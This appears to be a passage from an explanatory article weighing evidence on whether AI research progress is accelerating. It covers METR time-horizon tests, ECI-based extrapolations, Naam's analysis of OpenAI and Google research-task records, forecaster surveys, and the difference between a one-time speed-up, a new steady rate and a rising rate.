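METR has been trying to find better measures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) brought together METR's tests of public models in November, and its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

Forecasters have tried to estimate horizons above the ceiling from a model's ECI score. Among the models that METR had tested, the 80 per cent horizon doubled with about every five points. At 15 points a year, that gives a doubling every four months. Naam describes a chart on which Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This assumes that the old relation still holds among models that nobody can test directly, and that a point on Anthropic's index is worth the same as a point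 on Epoch AI's ECI.

### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam thinks such charts are badly misleading, because AI companies' records of how their models do on their own research work point to much shorter time horizons. OpenAI updated its figures in November, and Google released similar ones with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam calculates that the longest tasks OpenAI's models could complete 80 per cent of the time would take a person about 16 minutes, compared with about nine minutes for Google's. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google.

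Some of that gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. If researchers at OpenAI and Google timed their tasks by their own speed, the remaining gap would be about three or four times. Closing it would take about two doublings, or eight months at one doubling every four months, and a delay that short would do little to weaken the case for an explosion.

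Naam's more damaging finding is that between June and October, the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than predicted by METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid take-off. Because the gap is widening rather than constant, the benchmarks have been overstating the rate of progress, at least for the work that matters most to the feedback loop.

Four months is a short period, though, and the tasks changed during it. As models improve, researchers may give them harder work of the same length, or work with vaguer instructions, which would hold the success rate down even as the models got better. METR avoids this by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are neater than real research, which is Naam's complaint.

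The records from OpenAI and the report on Anthropic may both be accurate. METR found a faster pace on tasks that are easy to check, while Naam found slow progress on work that is often hard to check. Reinforcement learning needs checkable answers, so one would expect models to improve fastest where checking is easiest. Cunningham and colleagues likewise suggested that progress might speed up in only a narrow range of abilities. The important question for the feedback loop is how much of AI research falls within that range.

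### What forecasters expected

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and METR asked a small group of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the chance at about 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster at less than half that.

Anthropic's doubling by October 2026 makes those estimates look rather low but doesn't refute them, because the survey was about AI progress in general, while METR's result covers one company and one kind of task. The acceleration also surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

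Mowshowitz himself was not surprised. He thinks progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam compares the same scenario with OpenAI's and Google's records and finds that it overestimates the length of real research tasks more than a hundredfold. Mowshowitz is looking at the speed of research, and Naam at what a model can do unaided. A laboratory could double its speed with assistants that often fail, but it would still need people to notice the failures quickly.

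Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's records of the share of its research that its models lead. On that trend, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and the research would be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. Extrapolating a share that started near zero is risky because the last part of the work is likely to be the hardest to automate. The share also doesn't directly measure how fast the research goes.

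### A jump, a steeper line or a rising curve

If Anthropic's pace of progress really has doubled, it could return to the old rate, stay at the new one, or keep rising, as an intelligence explosion requires. The table illustrates each case with made-up numbers for an index that used to gain 15 points a year and gains 30 in the first year of every case.

| Years since the change | Old trend | One-time speed-up | New steady rate | Rising rate |
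|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
| 3 | 45 | 60 | 90 | 135 |

The three cases have the same total gain after one year, and METR had about one year of data. The timing of the gains within that year gives a little more information. A jump such as Mythos Preview, followed by gains at the old rate, would suggest a one-time speed-up. Even gains would suggest a new steady rate, and gains that grew each quarter would suggest a rising rate. METR saw evidence that some growth rates at Anthropic had recently risen further, but this is a weak sign because there were only a handful of models and each score was uncertain.

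A new steady rate of progress would be a dramatic change, but not an explosion. Points on the ECI correspond roughly to doublings of effective compute, so a straight line on the index means exponential growth, and a steeper straight line means faster exponential growth. Only a line that keeps getting steeper would show faster-than-exponential growth, and even then we couldn't tell from a finite record whether the steepening would continue.

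By the end of the second year, the three cases are 15 points apart, which is a year's progress at the old rate. That should be enough to tell them apart, as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate. In the earlier example, software added 21 points a year and compute added seven. If budgets then grew only as fast as the economy, so that compute doubled every 20 months, compute would add fewer than three points a year, and the total would fall from 28 to about 24. On a graph, this would look like a speed-up that had begun to fade, even if AI was helping researchers as much as before.
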